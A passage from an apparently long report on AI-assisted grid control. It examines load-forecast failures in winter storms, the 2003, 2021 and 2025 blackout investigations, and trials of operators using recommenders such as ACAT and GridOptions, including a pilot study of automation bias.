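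ERCOT switched from its main forecast to its backup, a General Electric system. The backup forecast for December 22 was about 5,900 megawatts too low. In a presentation the following February, ERCOT forecaster Calvin Opheim said that the backup's models could use only one weather provider, which led to higher errors "than if the Itron models had been operational", according to S&P Global. The upgrade was meant to improve forecasts in extreme weather and let staff choose among weather models, so ERCOT lost those features just before a storm in which it needed them. A senior ERCOT manager later said that temperatures had fallen further and faster than the national weather models predicted, which would have hurt any forecast that depended on a single weather source.

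Itron's director of forecasting denied that the software was at fault and said ERCOT had set the forecasts aside because it had not had time to test the new features thoroughly. In either account, staff had only days to find a replacement for a main system they could not trust.

Opheim's comparison doesn't show that switching to the backup was a mistake. He appears to have compared the backup with working main models, but in December ERCOT had to choose between the backup and a main system with a known fault. If, for example, a holiday lowers demand by 3 percent, counting it twice would make an otherwise good forecast about 3 percent too low, less than half the backup's 8 percent error on December 22. If the holiday effect were 10 percent, the backup would have been the better choice. Staff might also have corrected the double count by hand if they were sure it was the whole fault, but with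 a new system and a storm on the way, they had good reason to doubt that.

A fallback is therefore worth having only if it does better than the damaged assistant, and operators need to know that before an emergency. ERCOT could have run both systems through earlier cold spells and compared their errors on the coldest days. As with calibration, a full-year average is a poor measure of performance in storms. A fallback also needs different inputs. A simpler model that uses the same weather forecast will repeat that forecast's errors, and a model that uses fewer forecasts may do even worse.

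The upgrade went live in early December, so its first serious test came in winter weather, when there was little time to repair it. ERCOT later said it had fixed the holiday problem and would seek bids for an additional backup forecast from an outside supplier.

### Tropical Storm Isaias in Connecticut

The forecast for Tropical Storm Isaias, which reached Connecticut in August 2020, was much less accurate than any of these. A model built at the University of Connecticut predicts how many places on the local network a storm will damage, so that the utility can decide how many repair crews to call in. For Isaias, it predicted 3,000 to 6,000 damage locations. There were 21,669, more than three and a half times the top of the range.

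The model's forecast was wrong, and the utility separately failed to update its plan. An example with invented crew numbers shows how much each failure can delay repairs. Suppose each crew repairs six locations a day and the utility wants to finish in five days. It would need 200 crews for 6,000 locations, but those crews would take 18 days to repair 21,669. If managers saw the scale of the damage and added 400 crews after two days, the work would take between seven and eight days in total. The wrong forecast would then account for two or three days of the delay, and the unchanged plan for more than ten.

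The stated range may have made the error harder to recognise. Managers given a single figure of 4,500 might ask how far out it could be, but a range of 3,000 to 6,000 seems to answer that question already. If the range describes only the storms in the model's records, it leaves out the possibility that the next storm is of another kind. To give a useful warning, the assistant would need to say this and tell managers which early observation should make them abandon the forecast and plan again. One example would be crews finding more than 1,000 damage locations in the first tenth of the network they inspect.

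### Winter Storm Fern

In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern brought snow, ice and a long spell of cold to much of the same region as Elliott, and this time PJM's forecasts were too high. On January 22, PJM forecast a peak of about 147,000 megawatts for the morning of January 27, which would have broken its winter record of about 144,000. Demand never rose much above 140,000 megawatts during the cold spell. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put the day-ahead error at the peak hour at 7.65 percent on January 27 and 5.41 percent on January 28. The month's average was 1.87 percent.

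The forecast for January 27 was reasonable given the information available. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) explains that staff started from the record peak of a year earlier and added about 2,000 megawatts for growth in demand and another 2,000 for colder weather. The temperature, adjusted for wind, was 6 °F (about 3 °C) warmer than predicted. Weather forecasts were too cold all week, even those made only a day ahead.

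School and office closures lowered demand further. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools usually announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., a few hours before the morning peak. In the terms used earlier, this uncertainty is close to aleatoric, because a model can't learn from past data which schools will decide to close that night. PJM also doesn't know how much a given set of closures lowers demand, particularly now that more people can work from home. That uncertainty is epistemic, because more data could reduce it. ERCOT had similar trouble in the same storm. According to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), cloud cover kept parts of Texas slightly warmer than expected, and widespread closures reduced demand during the day.

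Fern is weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions than Elliott, because PJM attributes most of the error to the weather forecast. But *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor, reports that PJM's average demand over the ten days from January 24 was 5.6 percent higher than in any other ten-day period in its history. A designer who had studied only Elliott might have programmed an assistant to add 7 percent to its forecast in extreme cold, a correction that would have nearly doubled the error on January 27.

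The errors changed direction even within one winter. In mid-December 2025, temperatures were lower than forecast, and PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists modelling demand in the season's first cold spell among its challenges. On January 12, PJM's peak forecast was 3.56 percent too low, again because the weather was colder than predicted. The large errors two weeks later were forecasts that were too high. A warning that a forecast is outside its historical data should therefore usually widen the range on both sides, unless there is a specific reason to shift it one way.

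Gas for that weekend traded as a single package, so PJM had to decide by 9 a.m. on January 23, 95 hours before the forecast peak, which gas-fired stations would run until the morning of January 27. The temperature forecast improved only after PJM had made those commitments.

FERC and NERC reviewed Fern and a second storm, Gianna, in FERC's *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*, published in September. They found no significant disruption to the electricity or gas systems and credited better preparation, generators committed in advance and federal emergency orders. But FERC listed better demand forecasting among the improvements needed. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge". According to Power Magazine, Robb had earlier pointed out that Fern was less cold than first forecast and that closures had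 reduced demand, and he warned that a larger, longer and colder storm might have ended very differently.

### The costs of forecasting too much and too little

PJM's errors in Elliott and Fern were similar in size but carried different risks. If a forecast is too high, unneeded power stations start up and customers pay for them. A forecast that is too low can leave the operator with too little generation and no time to start more. In the worst case, the operator has to shed load in freezing weather, as happened in Texas during Winter Storm Uri in 2021.

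Operators allow for this by planning for more than the expected demand. How much more depends on the two costs. Let c be the cost of each megawatt of unneeded generation and s the cost of each megawatt of shortage. Adding one more megawatt to a planned capacity of x avoids a cost of s if demand turns out higher than x, and wastes c if it does not. It is worth adding capacity until the two balance:

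s × P(demand > x) = c × P(demand ≤ x)

which gives

P(demand ≤ x) = s / (s + c)

If a shortage costs 19 times as much as a surplus, the operator should plan for a level that demand has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding.

A numerical warning could change how much demand the operator plans for. Take a forecast of 127,000 megawatts, like PJM's for December 23, 2022, and suppose that its errors follow a bell curve. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 2 percent, the operator should plan for about 131,200 megawatts. The actual demand of 136,000 would exceed that by nearly 5,000. Now suppose the assistant recognises that the conditions are outside its data and raises the typical error to 5 percent. With the same central forecast, the operator should now plan for about 137,400 megawatts, which is enough to cover the actual demand. The assistant can prompt this larger margin by reporting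 that its forecast is less certain than usual, even if it can't tell that demand will be higher than forecast. These percentages are invented, and choosing 5 instead of 3 or 10 for a new kind of storm is as hard as estimating p was in the earlier comparison.

Grid companies often build some of this caution into the forecast itself. ERCOT told S&P Global that its day-ahead forecast is usually higher than actual demand because it takes a conservative approach. Travis Kavulla, of the power producer NRG Energy, said that such organisations typically overestimate demand so that more generation will be ready. But if a safety margin is hidden inside a forecast, someone may later mistake it for an error and remove it. PJM's correction for holiday over-forecasting had a similar effect, whether or not the over-forecasting had been deliberate. An assistant can avoid this by giving its best estimate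 and its safety margin as separate numbers, which also lets an operator see which of the two has changed.

Caution can be expensive. Over ten days around Fern, PJM paid $805 million in *uplift*, which mostly compensates power stations for running on PJM's orders when market prices do not cover their costs. Only part of that can come from the demand forecast, because gas prices were extraordinarily high and PJM committed stations early, doubting that they could start in the cold or obtain fuel. But Romero Luna credits PJM's conservative measures since Elliott with cutting fuel-related outages at the storm's worst point, from about 9,500 megawatts in Elliott to about 1,600 in Fern. PJM also had enough spare power to sell its neighbour MISO up to 3,000 megawatts of emergency energy on January 24.

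Still, if an assistant asked for this much caution on every unusual evening, operators and the companies that pay for generation would soon take its warnings less seriously, and might ignore one that mattered.

### Limits of the evidence

Investigators write with knowledge that nobody had during the storm. Someone who saw only the weather maps of December 22 might have found several reasons to expect a quiet holiday, even though, now that we know demand reached 136,000 megawatts, the temperature drop looks like an obvious reason to distrust a forecast of 127,000. The accounts also come from organisations with something to defend. PJM repeatedly calls its planning for Elliott "prudent". It was charging power-station owners for failing to perform, and PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info* records that federal regulators approved a settlement of the owners' complaints. These interests are a reason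 to be careful with PJM's view of who was at fault, though they don't make its demand figures wrong.

There are also too few cases to estimate how often an assistant is right in unfamiliar conditions. The errors at PJM, MISO, SPP and ERCOT are not independent evidence, because one mass of Arctic air caused them all and some of those grids bought forecasting software from the same companies. Investigators usually write reports on storms that went badly, not on record-cold mornings when the forecast was accurate, so a collection of post-mortems will make models look worse outside their historical data than they are.

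What a better warning would have changed is the hardest thing to establish afterwards, but PJM's account of Elliott allows a rough estimate. On the evening of December 23, about 3,000 megawatts of slow-starting generation could no longer start in time. PJM could have recalled another 1,692 megawatts from maintenance, but only with 72 hours' notice. It also did not call on the customers who needed two hours to cut their demand, because the evening peak would have passed before they responded. Those customers had committed to cut about 3,200 megawatts, though if they had performed like the customers PJM did call, they would have delivered perhaps a quarter of that.

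Together these come to about 5,500 megawatts, well short of the 9,000-megawatt forecast error and far short of the 47,000 megawatts missing the next morning. The customers needed only two hours' warning, but recalling the stations in maintenance would have required a warning by December 20, three days before the peak. An earlier warning might have helped in other ways, such as by leaving more water in the reservoirs at the pumped-storage plants, which PJM could not refill overnight. But the operators already knew that the forecast was doubtful, and nobody recorded what they would have done differently if they had been told how doubtful it was. Finding out would require replaying the storm with some operators given the warning and others not.

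## Blackout investigations: silent tool failures and the time operators had

During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's operators knew that their demand forecast was doubtful, but on August 14, 2003, operators in Ohio lost their alarm system and did not realise it for about an hour and a half. Soon after 4 p.m. that day, a blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Investigators reconstructed this blackout, the near-collapse of the Texas grid in 2021 and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025. No AI recommender caused these events, but the investigations show how a tool can fail unnoticed and how much time operators had to take over.

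### FirstEnergy's alarms

FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its control-room software was supposed to sound an alarm whenever a line tripped or a measurement crossed a limit. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm arrived at 2:14 p.m. The alarm program then stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up until they overflowed the memory.

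At 2:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and the system moved its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Support staff restarted the main server at 3:08. Its diagnostics showed all the expected programs running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. Alarms still weren't arriving, but the staff didn't ask the operators about them.

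The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies, which began to call FirstEnergy. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called at 2:32 to ask about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. AEP called again at 3:19, and an operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. AEP's staff then dismissed their own equipment's record of the trip as a "fluke".

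By then FirstEnergy had already lost another line. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of its high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and tripped, although none was carrying more than its emergency rating. After the first loss, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. The operators had 30 minutes to fix this, but the second line tripped after 26. At about 3:45 the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. At 4:05:57 a fourth line, Sammis-Star, tripped under heavy current and low voltage. The cascade that followed disconnected more than 508 generating units within seven minutes.

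### Why the operators trusted the silence

Nobody can watch every measurement on a grid, so operators rely on alarms to know where to look. On most days, no alarm means no problem. An invented example shows how strong the absence of an alarm can seem as evidence. Suppose that over 100,000 afternoons a line trips on 1,000, and that the alarms are dead on one afternoon in 200, whether or not a line trips. If working alarms catch every trip, only 5 trips go unannounced, compared with 99,000 afternoons that are quiet because no line tripped.

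Now a neighbour calls to report a trip. If neighbours always report real trips and make a mistaken report on one quiet afternoon in 100, then among calls that arrive without an alarm, 990 are mistaken for every 5 that are correct, so the operator has some excuse for dismissing this one. A second independent report raises the chance of a real trip to about one in three, and a third raises it to 98 percent. But an operator who knew the alarms were dead would put the chance at about 50 percent after a single call, and would check the circuit breakers.

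FirstEnergy's operators received several such reports, including calls from a nuclear plant about voltage spikes, but rarely shared them. One operator sat across the hall from another, and they kept separate handwritten logs, so no one put all the reports together. One operator concluded that the trouble had to be "somebody else's problem". The alarms had also failed before, and one employee told investigators that such failures were not unusual. The operators therefore had reason to suspect the alarms sooner than they did.

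A self-check could have removed the doubt. NERC's investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, lists the lack of an alarm-failure detector among the causes. An effective check would send a harmless test alarm through the whole system every minute, with a separate computer alerting the operators if the test alarm didn't reach their desks. This could have exposed the fault by about 2:16, nearly 50 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped. Checking only that the alarm program was running would not have been enough, since the diagnostics at 3:08 did that.

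The computer doing the checking has to be independent, because the stalled program carried over to FirstEnergy's backup server. Displays should also show how old their data are. Some of FirstEnergy's paper charts kept scrolling that afternoon while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

Even with an early warning, the operators would have worked without alarms for a while, checking one screen after another. Restoring the alarms required restarting the entire control system. Staff considered this at 3:42 and decided against it, because the grid was already in danger and a restart would have temporarily left them with fewer tools. They could have taken that risk more easily an hour earlier.

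### The regional coordinator's state estimator

MISO, which coordinated reliability across the region, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. One of its tools was a *state estimator*, software that computes the grid's condition from measurements and a model of which equipment is in service. The standard method chooses the state x that minimises:

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the model predicts for it, and σᵢ is that meter's typical error. If the model includes a line that is actually out of service, no state fits the measurements well, and the estimator can detect that its model is wrong from the large mismatch that remains.

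The check worked on August 14 at about 12:15 p.m., when the estimator showed a large mismatch because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had good results by 1:07. While looking for the fault, he had turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

Staff discovered this at about 2:40. When they restarted the automatic runs, the estimator failed again because another line had tripped at 2:02 and the model still included it. A MISO operator told the engineer that this line was in service, and a call to PJM established that it was not. The estimator produced a good result at 3:41, the same minute that FirstEnergy lost its third line. It was fully back in automatic operation by 4:04, two minutes before the cascade.

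The clear warning did not lead to a quick repair. Finding the cause of the mismatch took about 45 minutes at midday and an hour in the afternoon. There was no warning about the forgotten trigger, and roughly another hour and a half passed before anyone noticed it. Meanwhile, MISO had no working substitute for the estimator's early warnings. An assistant that correctly defers can also leave an operator without a working substitute.

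The state estimator at least showed that something was wrong, but another MISO tool, which monitored selected groups of lines, kept producing wrong answers. After FirstEnergy's first line tripped at 3:05, the tool still modeled that line as in service, so it predicted no overload from the loss of the next line, which tripped 26 minutes later. This is the closest parallel in 2003 to a recommender that keeps making recommendations in unfamiliar conditions.

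### Nine minutes in Texas

During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, ERCOT's operators could see the danger but had limited time to act. NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, written with FERC, describes how cold disabled power stations and cut the supply of gas to others. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts on the evening of February 14. At 12:18 a.m. on February 15, the frequency began to fall below its normal band around 60 hertz. ERCOT ordered 1,000 megawatts of load shedding at 1:20 a.m. and later another 1,000, but power stations kept failing.

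The frequency then fell below 59.4 hertz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protective relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid.

Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) reports ERCOT chief executive Bill Magness's account of the next orders. ERCOT immediately ordered another 3,000 megawatts of cuts. The frequency recovered for a few seconds, then dropped to 59.302 hertz. At 1:55 a.m., with about 4 minutes and 37 seconds left, ERCOT ordered another 3,500 megawatts. Two minutes later the frequency was back at about 59.7 hertz, and ERCOT ordered a final 2,000 megawatts at 2:00. Including the earlier orders, ERCOT ordered 10,500 megawatts of cuts in 40 minutes.

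Magness (2021) described ERCOT's data as preliminary in *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event*, but the later investigation supports the timing. It found that the frequency was below the trip level for just over four minutes, which is consistent with 4 minutes and 37 seconds remaining of a nine-minute limit.

These figures also give a rough "last time to decide". The nine minutes would have run out just before 2:00. If an order took about two minutes to take effect, as the recovery after 1:55 suggests, ERCOT had until about 1:57 to give one large enough. The operators had enough time to act because they had one number to watch and a remedy they were already using. It would have been a bad time for an assistant to hand them an unfamiliar problem, such as which of several switching plans to trust.

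The emergency continued for days, and at least one control centre lost its tools in that time. The US government's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021) records that a centre in Travis County, Texas, completely lost its ability to monitor or control the grid from 4:00 to 6:34 p.m. on February 15. Load shedding across the state was then nearing its peak of 20,000 megawatts. The report lists no customers cut off as a result, but designers should still plan for an assistant losing its data during an emergency.

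### Seconds in Spain and Portugal

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 began with voltage that was too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind. An assistant trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of this kind. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that investigators described the day as a typical spring day in south-west Spain, with wind and solar output following its usual pattern. A detector that looked only at weather, demand and generation could easily have missed the danger.

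Voltage depends heavily on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. Large coils called *shunt reactors* and some generators absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. When a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects because the voltage is too high, the voltage rises further and may cause another generator to disconnect.

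scatalan's *2025-April-28* lists two periods of oscillation in the grid, at 12:03–12:07 and 12:19–12:21 p.m., and the operators' attempts to damp them. These attempts worked, but they also reduced the power on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. They had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time.

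The cascade then moved too fast for anyone to intervene:

- At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada.
- At 12:33:16, after 19 seconds, another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17, 928 megawatts disconnected across several provinces.
- At 12:33:19, the frequency fell and the peninsula lost step with the rest of the European grid.
- By 12:33:21, all of Spain's alternating-current links to France and Morocco had opened.

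*Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025), by Spain's Committee for the analysis of the April 28 electricity crisis, puts the voltage at zero by 12:33:30, 33 seconds after the Granada loss. Digital Substation gives about 90 seconds for the cascade, which is roughly the time from 12:32:00 to zero voltage. In the minute before the Granada loss, according to Enlit World, Spain lost 208 megawatts of small wind and solar generation, and net demand on local grids rose by about 317 megawatts. Investigators had not explained these changes when they published their factual report in October 2025.

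Automatic load shedding started but could not stop the collapse. It is designed for a shortage of generation, but here it also reduced the flow on lines when lightly loaded lines were part of the problem. An assistant that had learned to shed load whenever frequency fell could have recommended the same inadequate remedy with great confidence.

Operators in Spain's control room also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and the amount generators supplied, according to pv magazine. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid company, stresses that voltage and frequency were acceptable until 12:03 and that the later events went far beyond the N-1 rule. The company has an interest in that account, but the account is compatible with the panel's finding that manual equipment and poor voltage control left the grid vulnerable. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts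 on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators could disconnect at voltages not far above the Spanish limit, so an alarm at that limit would have come very late.

### How much time each event allowed

The table gives the time between stages. It includes a smaller incident from ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), in which a broken wire led to growing overloads and the collapse of part of the grid.

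| Event | Stage | Time | Realistic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | Last valid alarm to first of the three line losses | 51 minutes | Deferral, if operators know the alarms are dead |
| Ohio, 2003 | First of the three line losses to loss of Sammis-Star | 60 minutes | Deferral early on, then prepared load shedding |
| Ohio, 2003 | Loss of Sammis-Star to end of cascade | 7 minutes | Automatic protection only |
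| Texas, 2021 | First load-shedding order to 59.4 hertz | About 30 minutes | Deferral to prepared operators |
| Texas, 2021 | Below 59.4 hertz to generators tripping | 9 minutes | Prepared load shedding |
| Czech Republic, 2025 | First fault to growing overloads | A couple of minutes | Prepared action |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | End of oscillations to Granada loss | About 12 minutes | Prepared switching of reactors |
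| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Granada loss to separation from France and Morocco | 24 seconds | Automatic protection only |

Deferral can't help until the operator notices the problem. In Ohio, 60 minutes passed between the first line loss and the loss of Sammis-Star, and the supervisor didn't recognise a possible emergency until about 40 minutes in.

The operators could have done less with the remaining 20 minutes than it seems. According to the Task Force's modelling, cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have prevented the blackout. Before 3:41, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts would probably have saved that line. The harm from delay in the earlier worked comparison would therefore have risen during the afternoon. But FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control, had no automatic load shedding in place and had not trained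 its operators on a simulator. The operators also could not have known the 1,500-megawatt figure, because investigators calculated it afterwards.

Operators can also run out of time waiting for a slow remedy. At 3:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange cuts in scheduled power transfers to relieve an overloaded line. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, but the line tripped six minutes after the request. The investigators found that the cuts would barely have reduced the overload anyway. An assistant should therefore show how long each option takes and how much it would help.

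In Spain, operators could have known only in hindsight that they had 12 minutes before the Granada loss. Unlike in Texas, no timer was running, and the voltage was still within its limits. An assistant that was unsure of its advice would probably also have been unsure how long the operator had. This favours fallbacks that start automatically at a threshold engineers chose in advance. Enlit World reports that the European panel, in a related proposal, addressed the automatic activation of reactors and called for alarm settings that allow for rapid voltage changes.

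### How far the comparison with AI goes

Operators have the same number of minutes to respond to an overheated line or a falling frequency whether the advice comes from an AI assistant or a colleague. An assistant that deferred during the last 24 seconds before the blackout in Spain would in effect have chosen to do nothing, and a written warning would have been no more useful.

The 2003 software failures are a looser comparison because either could have happened on a mild day with every line in service. FirstEnergy's alarm program had stalled, and MISO's analyst had forgotten to turn on a trigger. A test alarm would catch a stalled assistant, but not one that is running normally and giving bad advice in a new kind of storm. The state estimator's check is a better example for that case, because it compares the software's picture of the grid with outside measurements. It can show that a line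 is missing from that picture, but not that a recommended action is unwise when the picture is correct.

FirstEnergy's operators lacked information and did nothing. But an assistant that keeps making recommendations gives operators specific actions to take, and they might carry out a harmful one. The investigations provide no evidence of how often they would, because none of these control rooms had a system that recommended actions for operators to accept or reject.

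## Studies of operators working with recommendations and warnings

Trials offer more direct evidence of how operators respond to recommendations, but few have involved grid staff, and those were small. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tested a recommender with one engineer in 2022 and published a follow-up in 2023. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, evaluated GridOptions with eight operators in 2025. Neither the 2022 trial nor TenneT's evaluation deliberately gave participants bad advice. An older experiment with airline pilots did, so it gives a better idea of what an operator might do with a wrong recommendation in a storm.

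### A recommender tested on one engineer

The laboratory's recommender, ACAT, proposes changes that would bring a grid back within the N-1 rule. It compares the current pattern of demand and generation with known stable patterns, works out steps towards one of them, and uses a neural network to check that those steps would cause no new violations. The network was trained on simulations of one grid with a fixed layout, so a storm that brought down several lines would create conditions outside its training data.

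In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tried ACAT in a replica of a grid control room. The only participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems. He had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control-room operation, according to *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Over parts of three days, he solved seven simulated faults, with and without ACAT, on a test network that was new to him. He had a paper operations manual throughout and could ignore ACAT's advice.

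The table gives his times in seconds and a score for the size of his intervention, which combines switching operations with changes in generation. Lower scores are better, because every change costs money or adds some risk.

| Simulated fault | Difficulty | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Intervention without ACAT | Intervention with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north | Easy | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
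| High voltage in the west | Easy | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Overloaded lines in the west | Easy | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Lost transformer in the south | Medium | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse in the north | Medium | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse in the west | Medium | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Possible blackout | Hard | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

With ACAT, he was slower on four of the seven faults and made larger interventions on four. The zero is for a fault he solved from memory. He repeated three faults without ACAT and solved them in 150 to 194 seconds, so practice affected his times at least as much as ACAT did. Wenskovitch and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of ACAT on completion time.

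The lost transformer fault is the strongest evidence for ACAT. The engineer had already solved it once without ACAT, and with ACAT he halved the size of his intervention, to a score of 182. The score was 285 in a later repeat without ACAT, so ACAT probably did help him find a less disruptive plan. But he took longer to reach that plan than the 15 minutes his manual allowed for correcting the most serious low-voltage violations.

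The possible blackout was the closest the trial came to an emergency. The usual contingency software could not find a solution, so the engineer had only the manual and, in one of his two runs, ACAT. He prevented the blackout both times. Without ACAT he left one trivial violation. With it he removed every violation, but he took three minutes longer and changed more of the grid. He did the ACAT run first, so some of the extra time may be due to his inexperience with the network.

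The engineer mostly disregarded ACAT's advice. On a five-point scale, his average trust in ACAT ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 in five of the scenarios, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the written procedures. ACAT recommended load shedding too often and never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations. It also identified substations by number, while operators know them by name. The engineer said that interpreting ACAT's advice took him longer than carrying out his own solution.

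He solved every fault without load shedding, so he was right to reject that part of the advice. The researchers did not score each recommendation as right or wrong, so it is unknown whether he also rejected good advice. The trial shows that he made little use of the tool, but not whether he relied on it appropriately.

One of his mistakes had little to do with trust in ACAT. During the voltage collapse in the west, he found a plan that removed every violation in a test simulation. When he moved to the console that stood in for the real grid, he left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident it was unnecessary. The violations returned. Simulating the shortened plan first would have prevented this, but a warning about ACAT's reliability would not have.

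Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) report further experiments with operations engineering staff in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*. Staff who had the recommender made adjustments no larger than those of a participant without it in 57 percent of scenarios, and smaller than the recommender's own in 83 percent. If smaller adjustments are better, staff improved on the recommender's plans more reliably than access to it improved their own.

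### How GridOptions presents alternatives

GridOptions checks for overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead and proposes switching plans to relieve them. *GridOptions Tool*, a paper on its design, describes how the tool calculates power flows fast enough to screen all the relevant grid layouts. The tool then uses *quality-diversity optimisation*, a search that keeps a varied set of good plans instead of only the best one. The plans differ in how much they improve grid security and how complicated they are to carry out.

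*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) records how operators work through the tool's screens. An operator first sees a table of what will happen under the default strategy, finds the hours with overloads, and opens a second table to see which lines are affected and by how much. The operator studies the problem in this way before seeing any proposed strategies, then adds them to the first table, compares them and checks the line loadings under each. A drawing of the substation shows exactly which switches to operate.

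All eight of the tool's users, TenneT's senior operators, answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Nobody failed a task, and four of them needed no help. Three of the eight then did broader tasks freely and rated the workload and usability. On scales from 0 to 100, the average scores were 69 for trust, 92 for usability and 0 for workload.

Because the whole user group took part, the trust score describes TenneT's current users well, but it provides little evidence of how they would behave in an emergency. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a situation in which the AI gave a poorer solution, and that results might have differed under more stress. A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were easy. In a storm, the same operators would compare plans while answering telephones and handling alarms.

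Presenting several plans also does not protect against an error that they all share. According to the papers on GridOptions, its methods include *DC load flow*, a standard approximation that leaves out reactive power and differences in voltage. Screening every plan with this method alone could miss the kind of voltage problem that blacked out Spain and Portugal. A grid model that still treats a fallen line as in service could make every plan in the table wrong.

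*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), from TenneT and Delft University of Technology, is a design proposal, not an experiment. The researchers listened to senior and regional operators think aloud in two control-room sessions, then designed a different way of working for each timescale. A day ahead, the operator and the AI explore several possible weather forecasts. Within the day, they build a set of plans for different conditions. When a line fails in real time, the operator narrows the problem, for example by asking for solutions in one region that take less than five minutes. The AI then searches within those limits and shows the results with their trade-offs.

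This would use the operator's knowledge well and shorten the search. But Koster and colleagues assume that uncertainty falls as real time approaches, so that in an emergency the problem is clear and only time is short. That is usually true of weather forecasts, but it was not true in Ohio in 2003, when the regional coordinator's software still treated a tripped line as in service while the grid was failing. An assistant for storms has to handle great uncertainty and severe time pressure together, which none of their three patterns covers.

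Operators at Swissgrid, the Swiss grid company, did not want to use its Optimizer, a tool that recommends how to activate *control energy*, the reserve power that corrects small imbalances between supply and demand. They asked why a machine should suddenly do better at something they had done for decades (Swissgrid, 2026). The teams then agreed to try it, with the goal "to make the Optimizer's usage rate as high as possible". The tool now acts automatically. A usage rate is an understandable target for routine work, but it counts accepting bad advice as a success. For unfamiliar conditions, a company would need to count separately how often operators accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

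### Pilots given a poor route

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and contrary evidence too little. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded, as FirstEnergy's operators did. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how an assistant's design affects this bias.

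Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, planned detours around bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of a planning tool. Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, time and altitude. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set for turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

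The most important case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, which the researchers chose because the computer's suggestion was poor. The computer suggested an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not allow for the storms growing and joining. In another case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the computer's suggestion was good because the northern route had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds.

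| Version of the tool | Chose the better northern route to Joliet | Chose the poor eastern route to San Antonio |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sketches every route | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Computer finds a route on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Computer suggests a route at once | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

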